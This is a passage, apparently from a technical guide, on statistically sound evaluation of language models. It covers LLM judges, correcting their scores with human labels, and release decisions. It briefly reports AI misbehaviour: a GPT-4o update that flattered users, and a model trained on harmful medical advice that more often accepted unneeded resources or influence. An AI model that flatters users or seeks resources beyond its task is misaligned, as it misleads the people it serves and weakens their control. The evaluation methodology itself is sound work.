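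A standard test on the panel's scores nevertheless showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six topic pairs differed significantly. Essays on distance learning, for example, scored 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). The panel's main error was overrating essays about being busy, by 0.15 points, and it slightly underrated those about distance learning. These errors are tiny on a five-point scale, but with 860 scores they were enough to produce significant differences.

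The validation sample was typical. Across 300 random draws of the 30 essays per topic, the median kappa was 0.63, so most researchers who followed this procedure would have been reassured. The false finding would have been the same every time, because it came from the judges' scores for all 860 essays. After those scores were corrected with the human ratings, by a method the next section explains, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

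Arawjo chose the four topics because their human scores were nearly equal. The example therefore shows that a well-validated panel can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens. The judges were fairly small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger judges might have smaller biases, but checking this would still require human ratings.

A second demonstration shows that a judge can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated two versions of an AI tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. One version wrote more plainly and was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its feedback was shorter, and the simulated judge favoured longer feedback. In the main example, the judge scored the better version 0.08 points lower than the other, even though the judge's scores agreed closely with human scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.83). Arawjo designed the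 bias to cancel the improvement, so the example shows how this can happen but is not evidence about real judges.

### Agreement depends on the trait and on the raters

Pooling can also hide differences between the traits a judge scores. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several language models rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They rated 21 dimensions, each on 50 conversations.

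The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (median weighted kappa of 0.60 versus 0.58), and much better than the crowdworkers did. But its kappa on individual dimensions ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Agreement was highest on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which is easy to see in the text because it mostly involves asking questions. It was lowest on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

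Chance explains some of this range, because a kappa near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.1 with 50 conversations. Chance alone might spread 21 equally good results over about 0.4, but the actual spread is 0.69. Pairs of experts reached agreement of between 0.35 and 0.51 on dismissed emotions, so the judge's low figure there isn't simply due to an impossible task. A developer who relied on the median would trust the judge on the kind of fault it was worst at recognising.

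Kumar and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are generally reliable where experts are reliable. This is a fair summary, and it suggests measuring how well experts agree with each other before blaming the judge. But experts may also be the wrong reference. The people seeking support had themselves rated the replies on six dimensions, and the experts' median agreement with those ratings was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. The researchers suspect that both support-seekers and crowdworkers rated generously. Even so, we can't assume that a judge that matches experts measures how supported people feel.

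A judge's agreement on one kind of item is also a poor guide to its agreement on another. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the reference was human preference, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the answers were objectively right or wrong.

### A stricter test for replacing people

A kappa of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person would do in the judge's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make that comparison directly. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the test then works as follows:

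1. Set one person aside and check, item by item, whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.
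4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

This is stricter than reaching a conventional kappa because the burden of proof is on the judge. Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. With simple instructions and no examples, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Results again varied by trait. In ratings of skin lesions, the models that could process images passed on colour but struggled with shape. Four worked examples helped most of the models, and two then passed on SummEval.

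The original test needs raters who share items, but in many datasets each item has a different set of raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used the best of five prompting methods. The 47% figure is probably a little too high if the same data were used to choose the prompt and run the test.

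*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison from software engineering. It groups items by how much people agreed on them and compares the judge with a held-out person within each group. On three benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline overall.

Passing such a test is good evidence that a judge can replace one person in labelling items like those tested. It is weaker evidence that the judge can compare two models, because the test still pools their replies. If individual people match the group's verdict on 90% of replies, the judge in the earlier example, at 93%, would probably pass. But people tend to make different errors, which partly cancel when several people rate the replies. Most of the judge's errors (120 of 140) favour the longer replies, so they add up to a bias.

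### When a ranking is enough

Many decisions don't need an accurate score. A developer with twenty candidate prompts may only want to discard the worst ten before people look at the rest. An imperfect judge can do this well, because its mistakes matter less when the candidates are far apart in quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a finding from text ranking that judges disagree mostly about pairs of similar quality, which limits how much their disagreements affect the overall order.

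The bound from the earlier example gives a rough check. If the judge and people agree on 93% of replies, the judge's bias can change the gap between two models by at most 14 points. A 20-point lead therefore has the right sign, apart from sampling error, while a 3-point lead could easily have the wrong one. The bound applies only if replies are marked good or bad and agreement is measured on a random sample of both models' replies, so agreement on a standard benchmark can't be used instead.

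On some tasks, judges can't even rank models reliably. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), on marketing ideas, found that judges' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. It recommends against using judges to select models for this kind of work. A developer can check for this problem cheaply by having people rank a few models that the judge has placed far apart. If people rank even these models in a different order, the judge is no use for choosing between close candidates.

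## Correcting automatic scores with a sample of human labels

An automatic judge that is too biased to decide a close comparison can still reduce the number of human ratings needed. The judge scores every item, people rate a random sample of the same items, and the developer uses that sample to measure the judge's average error and subtract it from its average score. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removed the false difference between Arawjo's essay topics.

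Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named the method in 2023, but Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already combined automatic scores with human ratings this way in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018). They borrowed the technique from computer simulation, where statisticians call it control variates.

### Five replies, two human ratings

In this invented example, a judge and a person each rate five chatbot replies for honesty from 1 to 10:

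| Reply | Judge | Human | Human minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| D | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| E | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The developer wants to know the average human rating, which is 5, but can collect only two human ratings. Suppose A and B are picked at random. Their average human rating is 3, which is too low because both replies happen to be poor. The judge's average over all five replies is 7, which is too high because the judge tends to overrate replies. On A and B, its scores were an average of 2.5 points above the human ratings, so the developer subtracts 2.5 from 7 and gets 4.5, which is closer to 5 than either 3 or 7.

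Across the ten possible pairs, the human ratings alone give estimates between 3 and 7, while the corrected estimates all lie between 4.5 and 5.5. Both sets average exactly 5.

### Why a poor judge doesn't bias the estimate

With N items in total and n of them labelled by people, the estimate is

estimate = (average judge score on all N items) + (average of human minus judge on the n labelled items)

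Because the labelled items are a random sample, the second term equals, on average, the human mean minus the judge's mean over all items. Adding the two terms cancels the judge's mean and leaves the human mean. This holds however inaccurate the judge is.

A poor judge does make the estimate noisier. Imagine one that gets the five replies backwards and scores them 9, 8, 7, 7 and 4. The ten corrected estimates still average 5, but they now range from 1.5 to 8.5, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A tuning weight λ takes care of this:

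estimate = (average human rating, labelled items) + λ × (average judge score, all items − average judge score, labelled items)

At λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and at λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The formula also shows why the correction works. The judge's average score for A and B is 5.5, below its average of 7 for all five replies. As a pair, A and B are therefore probably worse than average, so the developer should raise their average human score to compensate.

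The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, which is the slope of the line that best predicts a human rating from a judge score. For the backwards judge it is −1.14, which puts the ten estimates between 4.4 and 5.6. A judge that reliably scores backwards is therefore almost as useful as an accurate one. With the best weight, the estimate is never noisier than one based on the human ratings alone. In practice the developer has to estimate λ from the labelled items, which makes little difference with hundreds of labels but matters with a dozen.

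### How many human ratings a judge is worth

Let ρ be the correlation between judge and human scores on individual items, and σ² the variance of the human ratings. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var = σ² × (ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n)

The judge can predict a share ρ² of the variation in human ratings, and the developer averages that share over all N items. The remaining share is visible only on the n labelled items. The effective sample size, the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without a judge, follows directly:

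n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the earlier example, the judge agreed with a rater on 88 of 100 replies and had a correlation of 0.60 with that rater, so ρ² is 0.36. If the judge scores 2,000 replies and people rate 100 of them, the corrected score is about as precise as an average of 152 human ratings.

Kim arrives at the same result from research on missing data. In her design, the human rating is missing for most items. An analyst can fill in missing values with predictions, or weight each observed value by the inverse of its probability of being observed. A doubly robust estimator does both, and it remains valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. The developer sets each item's probability of being rated, so the estimator is valid however bad the judge's predictions are.

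Kim writes π for the share of items that people rate and n* for the target number of human ratings. Her design formula is

σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − ρ²)]

Substituting n/N for π turns the right-hand side into σ²(ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n), the variance given above, so her n* is the effective sample size. Solving for n gives the number of labels to collect:

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

In Kim's main example, an investigator needs the precision of 200 human ratings and has a judge with ρ² = 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65 of them. However many more items the judge scores, the number of labels can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60. The same formula gives the requirements for other judges:

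| ρ² | Judge scores 400 items | Judge scores 2,000 items | Unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 labels | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Using a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed much more than collecting additional scores from the same judge. The last column also lets readers quickly adjust any human sample size by multiplying it by 1 − ρ². Detecting a 3-point gap between two models that differ on 20% of items took about 1,740 items, and still takes at least 1,040 human-labelled items with a judge at ρ² = 0.4. A judge can save a large share of the labelling, but it seldom reduces the number of labels needed from thousands to dozens.

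Kim's formula needs a value for ρ² before the study begins. This usually comes from a pilot, and small pilots give unreliable estimates. If 30 items give an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.85. If the true value is 0.5, the planned 65 labels are worth 126 ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a conservatively low value, and at 0.5 the study would need 106 labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, pppower, for such calculations.

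### Correcting a comparison of two models

In the previous section, human raters rated 84% of the old version's replies as good and 80% of the new version's, but the automatic judge's bias towards long replies gave the new version a 6-point lead. To correct this, the developer collects human labels for each version and estimates the judge's error on each separately. On average, the corrected scores are 84% for the old version and 80% for the new one, which restores the old version's true 4-point lead.

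The labels still have to be numerous enough. If the judge marks 10,000 replies per version and people rate 400 of each, the typical intervals for the new version's lead are:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | +5.0 to +7.0 points |
| Human ratings alone | −9.3 to +1.3 |
| Judge corrected with human ratings | −7.5 to −0.5 |

Only the corrected estimate shows that the new version is worse. Estimating a single error from both versions' combined labels would not have shown this, because the judge's errors of −4 and +6 points nearly cancel when averaged.

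When both versions answer the same items, the developer can apply the correction to the differences between their scores. People rate both replies to each labelled item, and the difference between the two ratings replaces the human score. The difference between the judge's two scores replaces the judge's score. The formulas stay the same, but ρ becomes the correlation between human differences and judge differences.

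In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) developed this paired version and tested it on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. These contain human ratings of 11 to 17 translation systems and scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics. Rating each system on different source texts, instead of rating all systems on the same ones, raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

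The automatic scores helped less in paired comparisons. Their average correlation with individual human ratings was between 0.27 and 0.43, while with differences in ratings it was only 0.17 to 0.25. People and metrics both give lower scores to texts that are hard to translate, but this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A correlation of 0.25 reduces the number of labels needed by about 6%. A developer planning a paired study should estimate ρ from differences, because the correlation for single replies will usually be too high.

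### Coverage on translation data

Since people had rated every translation in these datasets, Gao and colleagues could treat the full set of ratings as the truth. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 labelled texts and 800 unlabelled ones, computed a 95% interval for the difference between two systems, and checked how often the interval contained the true difference.

With GEMBA, a metric that asks a language model to rate translations, the uncorrected intervals were very narrow but contained the true value only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. These coverage figures may be slightly too high, because each draw took up to 1,000 texts from datasets with as few as 1,098.

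For some pairs of systems, a test using MetricX, a stronger metric, on all the drawn texts detected the better system less often than a test using only the small human-labelled sample. An unbiased metric should have done better with so much more data. The corrected test consistently detected more differences than the test using human ratings alone.

These results suggest choosing an automatic metric by how much human labelling it saves. Gao and colleagues define a saving ratio as the squared correlation between the difference in two systems' human scores and the difference in their metric scores, averaged over all pairs of systems. If the ratio is 0.4, a developer with plenty of metric scores needs about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. The ratio measures how useful a metric is after correction, so a metric that differs from human labels in a consistent way can still have a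 high ratio.

The saving ratio also separated the metrics more clearly than existing measures did. On the English–German data, it differed significantly between the two metrics in 412 of the 465 pairs, compared with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy, the measure recent WMT competitions used. This doesn't show that the saving ratio is better for choosing a metric to use without human labels.

### Why the savings are often small

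Chaganty and colleagues tested their method on summaries and answers to questions, and it saved only 7–13% of the cost of human evaluation. One reason was that their automatic metrics, which mostly counted overlapping words, were poor measures of the quality of individual answers. ROUGE-L, a common metric of this type, had a correlation of only 0.31 with human ratings of one system's answers. Its average scores for whole systems followed the human averages closely, but the saving depends on the correlation between individual scores.

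The other reason was disagreement between raters, which limits even a perfect judge. Chaganty and colleagues express the saving as a data efficiency, the factor by which the automatic metric multiplies the value of each human rating:

data efficiency = (1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

In this formula, ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of unlimited raters, and γ is the variance due to raters divided by the variance due to real differences between items. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00. Even a metric that predicted the average opinion perfectly would then only halve the number of ratings needed, because individual raters would still differ from that average.

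A judge's ρ² with single ratings cannot exceed the intraclass correlation between raters. If two raters correlate at 0.5, the best possible judge halves the number of labels needed, and a judge with ρ² = 0.4 is close to that limit.

Making the ratings less noisy raises the limit. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct a summary and measured how much they changed it, γ fell to 0.36, so a perfect metric could multiply the value of each rating by 3.8. But each correction cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing is a somewhat different measure from perceived quality.

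Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if answers are either right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds even when the human labels contain no noise.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of its answers, so the judge makes mistakes as often as the model. In the best case, every mistake is a correct answer that the judge rejects. The judge then rejects 20% of the answers, only half of which are wrong. This gives ρ² = 0.44, so each label is worth at most 1.8. If half the mistakes are instead wrong answers that the judge accepts, ρ² falls to 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25.

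In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a set of exam questions, Dorner and colleagues rarely saved more than half the labels, and did so only when one of the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since, but so have the models being tested, and a developer evaluating its best new model often has no better judge available.

A judge can be better at recognising flattery than the tested model is at avoiding it, so the limit doesn't always apply to behaviour tests. It does apply once the fault becomes rarer than the judge's mistakes, so the same judge becomes less useful as a chatbot improves. If 3% of replies flatter the user and the judge mislabels 5% of replies, using the judge can save at most 36% of the human labels, and only if it catches every flattering reply.

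### Choosing which items people label

The simplest design labels every item with the same probability. The best share depends on prices. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a formula for it. If the judge's scores predict the human ratings as well as a straight line allows, it simplifies to

share to label = √((c_judge/c_human) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²)

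At the earlier prices for hate-speech labels, $0.001 from a model and $0.083 from a person, a developer whose judge has ρ² = 0.7 should have people label about 7% of the items. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the judge scores about 975 items and people rate 70 of them, for a total of $6.80. Rating 200 items by hand would cost $16.60, so the saving hardly pays for building the judge. If the ratings came from an oncologist who charges about $83 each, the same judge would save roughly $11,600. The method is most valuable where experts are expensive, provided they agree with each other well enough for ρ² to be high.

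A developer can reduce the number of labels a little further by labelling a larger share of the items where the judge is unreliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. To match 200 human ratings, the design with the fewest labels uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 102. A badly chosen split needs 150 labels from the first group and 45 from the second, more than twice as many as the best one.

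In general, the fraction of each group to label should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's errors in that group. If ratings vary equally in every group, this means it should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²). Because of the square root, the labelling rates differ much less than the judge's reliability does, and the savings are modest. In Kim's calculations, the savings were 12.9% when the groups' ρ² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

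Angelopoulos and colleagues extend this to individual items. Under their rule, the probability that a person labels an item is proportional to the judge's expected error on it, and a person always labels the most uncertain items. The rule helps most when items vary a lot in difficulty. But it requires a good guess of where the judge will be wrong, which the developer has little basis for at the start of a study.

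Any rule for choosing which replies to label has to select each reply with a known probability, and the correction has to weight each labelled reply by the inverse of that probability. If people label only the replies that look hardest, the correction will be wrong. For example, an automatic judge might score replies 1 point too high on average but 3 points too high on hard replies. A developer who labelled only the hard replies would then subtract 2 points too many from the average score.

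A single weight λ can also waste information. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the automatic scores are high for both very low and very high true values. Their overall correlation with the true values is zero, so the best weight is zero and the scores do not reduce the variance. Using the scores only for items above a threshold, where they rise with the true values, reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to labelled and unlabelled items. Finding a good filter in real data also takes labels, so filtering is more useful in large studies than in small ones.

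### Rules for small samples

Arawjo's evalstats library applies prediction-powered inference to nine common hypothesis tests. Its documentation in the paper includes thresholds that are one author's rules of thumb, based on simulations:

- The judge should reach ρ² of at least 0.4. At that level, labels were worth about 1.6 times as much on average in the simulations, and at least 1.36 times as much in the worst case.
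- Below 0.2, the developer should discard the judge's scores or improve the judge.
- People should label at least 30 items per condition, which here means per model version. The library reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

For scores that follow a normal curve, estimating λ multiplies the variance by about (n − 2)/(n − 3), an increase of 8% with 15 labels and 4% with 30. With 15 labels, using a judge with ρ² below about 0.08 therefore makes the estimate less precise. In simulations with occasional extreme scores, Gao and colleagues found that the standard corrected test produced too many false positives when there were few labels, because its estimates of the variance and of λ were unstable. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from randomly reversing the signs of the differences, was more reliable but detected fewer real differences. It also assumes that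 the differences are distributed symmetrically.

The thresholds for ρ² are more debatable. Kim argues that a judge can be useful without high agreement, since even a modest correlation reduces the number of human ratings needed. Which position makes sense depends on the price of a rating. A judge with ρ² = 0.15 would save at most 30 of 200 ratings, which is worth about $2,500 if the raters are oncologists and about $2.50 if they are crowdworkers.

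Arawjo also warns against using the same labels to improve the judge and later correct its scores. If a developer adjusts the judge's instructions after reading where it disagrees with the human labels, the judge will fit those items better than the others. The error measured on those items will then be too low, and the correction will be too small. The developer should set aside separate items for tuning before looking at the data.

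If the judge and the human agree on all 30 labelled items, the estimated error is also misleading: it is exactly zero with no uncertainty, although by the rule of three the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items per condition, one with a small positive error and one with a small negative error, and disclosing them in the report.

The method removes the judge's bias relative to the people who supplied the labels, but none of these precautions corrects the human ratings themselves. If OpenAI had corrected a judge with its users' thumbs-up clicks in April 2025, it would have precisely estimated how much people liked the flattering GPT-4o.

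### Modelling the judge's mistakes

For yes/no marks, a developer can instead estimate two error rates. The true positive rate is the share of faulty replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags. (The latter is a property of the judge, unlike the false-positive rate of a significance test.) The share of faulty replies is then

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate)

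Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. If a judge flags 12.5% of replies, catches 80% of faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, the true rate of faulty replies is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety test on this idea. The developer sets a maximum failure rate, converts it into a maximum share of flagged replies, and then lowers that threshold to allow for sampling error. With the error rates above and a maximum failure rate of 10%, the converted threshold is 12.5%. If the developer estimated the error rates from 10 faulty and 90 acceptable replies, and the judge marked another 10,000, the model passes at the 5% significance level only if the judge flags fewer than 8.5% of them.

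The advantage is that the developer learns what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps in choosing or improving one. The cost is precision, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. If 10% of replies are faulty, the standard errors with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge marks are:

| Method | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0 points |
| Estimated error rates | 3.3 points |
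| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points |

Here the error-rate method is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the direct evidence that 10 of the 100 labelled replies were faulty. A developer can get the benefits of both methods by using prediction-powered inference for the estimate and reporting the judge's two error rates next to it.

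*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses all the data at once. Its method finds the failure rate and the two error rates that make the observed human and judge marks most probable, while keeping the error rates within plausible ranges estimated from the labels. These limits make the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but they bias it if a range excludes the true error rate.

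The method's mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. When Shen and colleagues also divided the items by the judge's confidence, the error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels, which makes the method attractive for tracking a single model on a small budget. It is riskier for a close comparison of two models, where a small difference in their bias could decide the result.

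### Adding a judge to preference votes

Leaderboards based on user votes need more precision, and they could use the same correction. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

These voting sites make this difficult because they choose pairs of models with unequal or changing probabilities. For example, they may show new or closely ranked models more often, and adjust the choice as votes arrive. PP-Rank, a method by Sargent and colleagues, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability with which the site chose that pair. It then combines the votes with a judge's predictions on additional prompts to estimate Bradley–Terry scores. Each pair of models has its own tuning weight, so the judge's predictions can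 count heavily for some comparisons and not at all for others.

In experiments with simulated data, PP-Rank reduced the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision, partly because the site could favour cheaper comparisons. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if the judge is imperfect, the site has to keep choosing some pairs at random, however many judge predictions it collects.

The number of real votes a judge can save depends on how well it predicts them, and the evidence is discouraging. Even when all twelve judges in the analysis described earlier chose the same answer, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. If each answer wins about half the time, that agreement corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.04, which would save roughly one vote in 25.

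## Reaching one verdict and repeating the assessment over time

With enough human labels, a developer can get a trustworthy estimate of a single measure, such as the share of replies that flatter the user. But a release decision has to account for many measures, and usually some improve while others get worse. The developer also makes such decisions several times a year, and small mistakes can add up.

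### An index, minimum standards or an investigation

A weighted index multiplies each score by its importance and adds up the results. In this invented example, five measures have equal weight:

| Share of replies that are | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% | 86% |
| Factually accurate | 85% | 88% |
| Correct, when the user asks for code | 70% | 74% |
| Clear | 82% | 85% |
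| Free of flattery | 90% | 78% |
| Index | 81.4 | 82.2 |

The index rises by 0.8 points even though the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 22%. Different weights could reverse the verdict, but the new version scores higher whenever flattery has less than a quarter of the total weight.

In a preliminary experiment for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a model trained on harmful medical advice declined offers of unneeded resources or influence about 18 percentage points less often than before, but its overall score on seven traits didn't change. With new questions, the drop was still 12 points.

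A minimum standard on each measure prevents good scores elsewhere from hiding a decline. The standard can be absolute, such as at least 85% of replies free of flattery, or relative to the old version. An absolute standard alone would let a score fall from 98% to 86%. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluating AI agents describes similar options for scoring a single task: a weighted total, a requirement that every check pass, or a hybrid. For releases, a hybrid seems best, with strict standards for the few faults that no improvement could make up for and an index for choosing among the versions that meet them.

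Neither rule works well when different kinds of evidence conflict. Statisticians often combine two estimates by weighting each by 1/SE², which is sensible if both estimate the same quantity without bias. But if user votes had a standard error of 0.5 points and expert ratings had one of 5 points, the votes would get 99% of the weight, even if only the experts were measuring the right thing.

The alternative is to stop and investigate. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o update, when it committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence if necessary. The next measurement depends on the conflict:

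| Conflict | Likely cause | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores are good, but experts are uneasy | The items don't cover the fault | How often blinded raters find the suspected fault in fresh random replies |
| Users prefer the new version, but experts don't | Users like something that isn't good for them, or the experts have unusual tastes | The disputed trait itself, and users' opinions a week later |
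| The LLM judge and human raters favour different versions | The judge's errors differ between versions | More human labels for both versions |
| A difficult offline test gets worse, but live use doesn't | The fault is rare in live use, or the live test is too small | The smallest increase the live test could have detected |

Investigating the updates that make testers uneasy blocks far fewer good ones than vetoing them all. In the earlier example of 20 updates, vetoing stopped 1.6 bad updates and 5.4 good ones on average. If the developer instead investigates those seven, and then rejects 90% of the bad updates and 5% of the good ones, it blocks about 1.4 bad updates and 0.3 good ones. The developer should set a deadline and a pass mark before the investigation starts, because otherwise a team under pressure to launch can keep looking until it finds a reassuring number.

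### Is the new version worse by more than a margin?

A relative standard needs a rule for dealing with chance. The simplest rule is to approve the new version if its observed score is no more than, say, 3 points below the old one's. In simulations for *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), with tests of 20 to 200 items, this rule approved 29–42% of versions that were truly worse. The paper's own product still approved 22–35%. It blocks a version when the estimated probability of a relevant decline reaches 80%, but even with 200 items that probability averaged only 64% for the worse versions.

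Both rules lead to too many approvals when the evidence is weak. In a non-inferiority test, the developer instead assumes that the new version is worse by at least a margin Δ, the largest decline it would accept, until the data show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the rule for comparing a new prediction model with a reference, which is to reject that assumption if the lower confidence bound for the difference lies above −Δ. If the bound is the lower end of a 90% interval, the chance of approving a version that is worse by Δ or more is at most 5%.

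These invented results show how the verdict can differ from an ordinary significance test when the margin is 3 points:

| 90% interval for new minus old | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +0.5 to +4.5 points | Better |
| −1.5 to +2.5 | Not unacceptably worse, and perhaps no different |
| −2.6 to −0.4 | Worse, but by less than the margin |
| −5.0 to +3.0 | Inconclusive, so not approved |
| −7.0 to −3.5 | Unacceptably worse |

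An ordinary test finds no significant difference in both the second and the fourth row, but only the second justifies approval. If the versions are truly equal and differ in outcome on a share d of paired items, the number of items needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/Δ²

With d = 20% and a margin of 3 points, this gives about 1,370 items.

The margin depends on a judgement about harm and is fixed in advance, as in an equivalence test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would have serious consequences. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed coding models, uses 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. Its main verdicts stay the same across a narrow range of margins, from 2.6 to 3.1 points. A margin in percentage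 points can also be too generous for rare faults. If a fault affects 3% of replies, a 2-point margin allows it to become two thirds more common.

Repeated approvals can also hide a gradual decline. With 2,000 paired items and d = 20%, a version that is truly 1 point worse passes a test with a 3-point margin about 64% of the time. Five such releases in a row would make the model 5 points worse, although each stayed within the margin. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that this decline is known as "bio-creep" in research on approving updates to medical devices. To detect it, evaluators can compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

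*TAME* (2026) measured something similar in a system that repeatedly edits its own prompt. When the system accepted edits based on small samples without a safety margin, 45% of the accepted edits brought no gain on the test set. In 7 of 10 runs, the average score at some point fell more than 0.02 below an earlier level, and in two runs the score in a single category fell more than 0.2 below its starting level. Requiring a lead of one or two standard errors prevented both kinds of fall, but with the stricter requirement, two of the ten runs accepted no edits.

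### Twenty measures and five looks at the data

If a developer tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's correction brings this back to at most 5%, whether or not the measures are independent. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. For five measures:

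| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Significant |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | Not significant; stop here |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant |
| 0.400 | 0.050 | Not significant |

Without a correction, four of the five would count as significant. For comparing every pair among several models on the same items, Arawjo recommends refinements of this idea: Shaffer's procedure, which uses the logical links between the comparisons, and the Romano–Wolf procedure, which uses the correlations in the data. Arawjo advises against using Romano–Wolf with fewer than 30 items.

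Corrections for multiple testing suit a company that wants to announce improvements, but they are riskier in a search for harm because they make real declines harder to detect. A decline that a single test would detect 80% of the time has only about a 41% chance of passing Holm's first threshold for 20 measures. A better approach is to retest any measure that raises an uncorrected alarm, using fresh items. If the retest also uses the 5% level, the chance that any false alarm survives both tests is about 5% across the 20 measures, and the chance of confirming the real decline is 64%.

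Minimum standards need no correction of this kind when a version must pass a non-inferiority test on every measure. A version that is unacceptable on even one measure has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so of being approved. But this rule can also reject good versions. With 80% power on each of 20 independent measures, an unchanged version would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2.5 times as many items per measure, which is a good reason to keep the list of strict standards short.

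Testing data repeatedly as it accumulates has a similar effect. If a company checks an A/B test five times at evenly spaced points and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, its false-positive rate is about 14%. Using a threshold of about 0.016 at each check brings the rate back to 5%.

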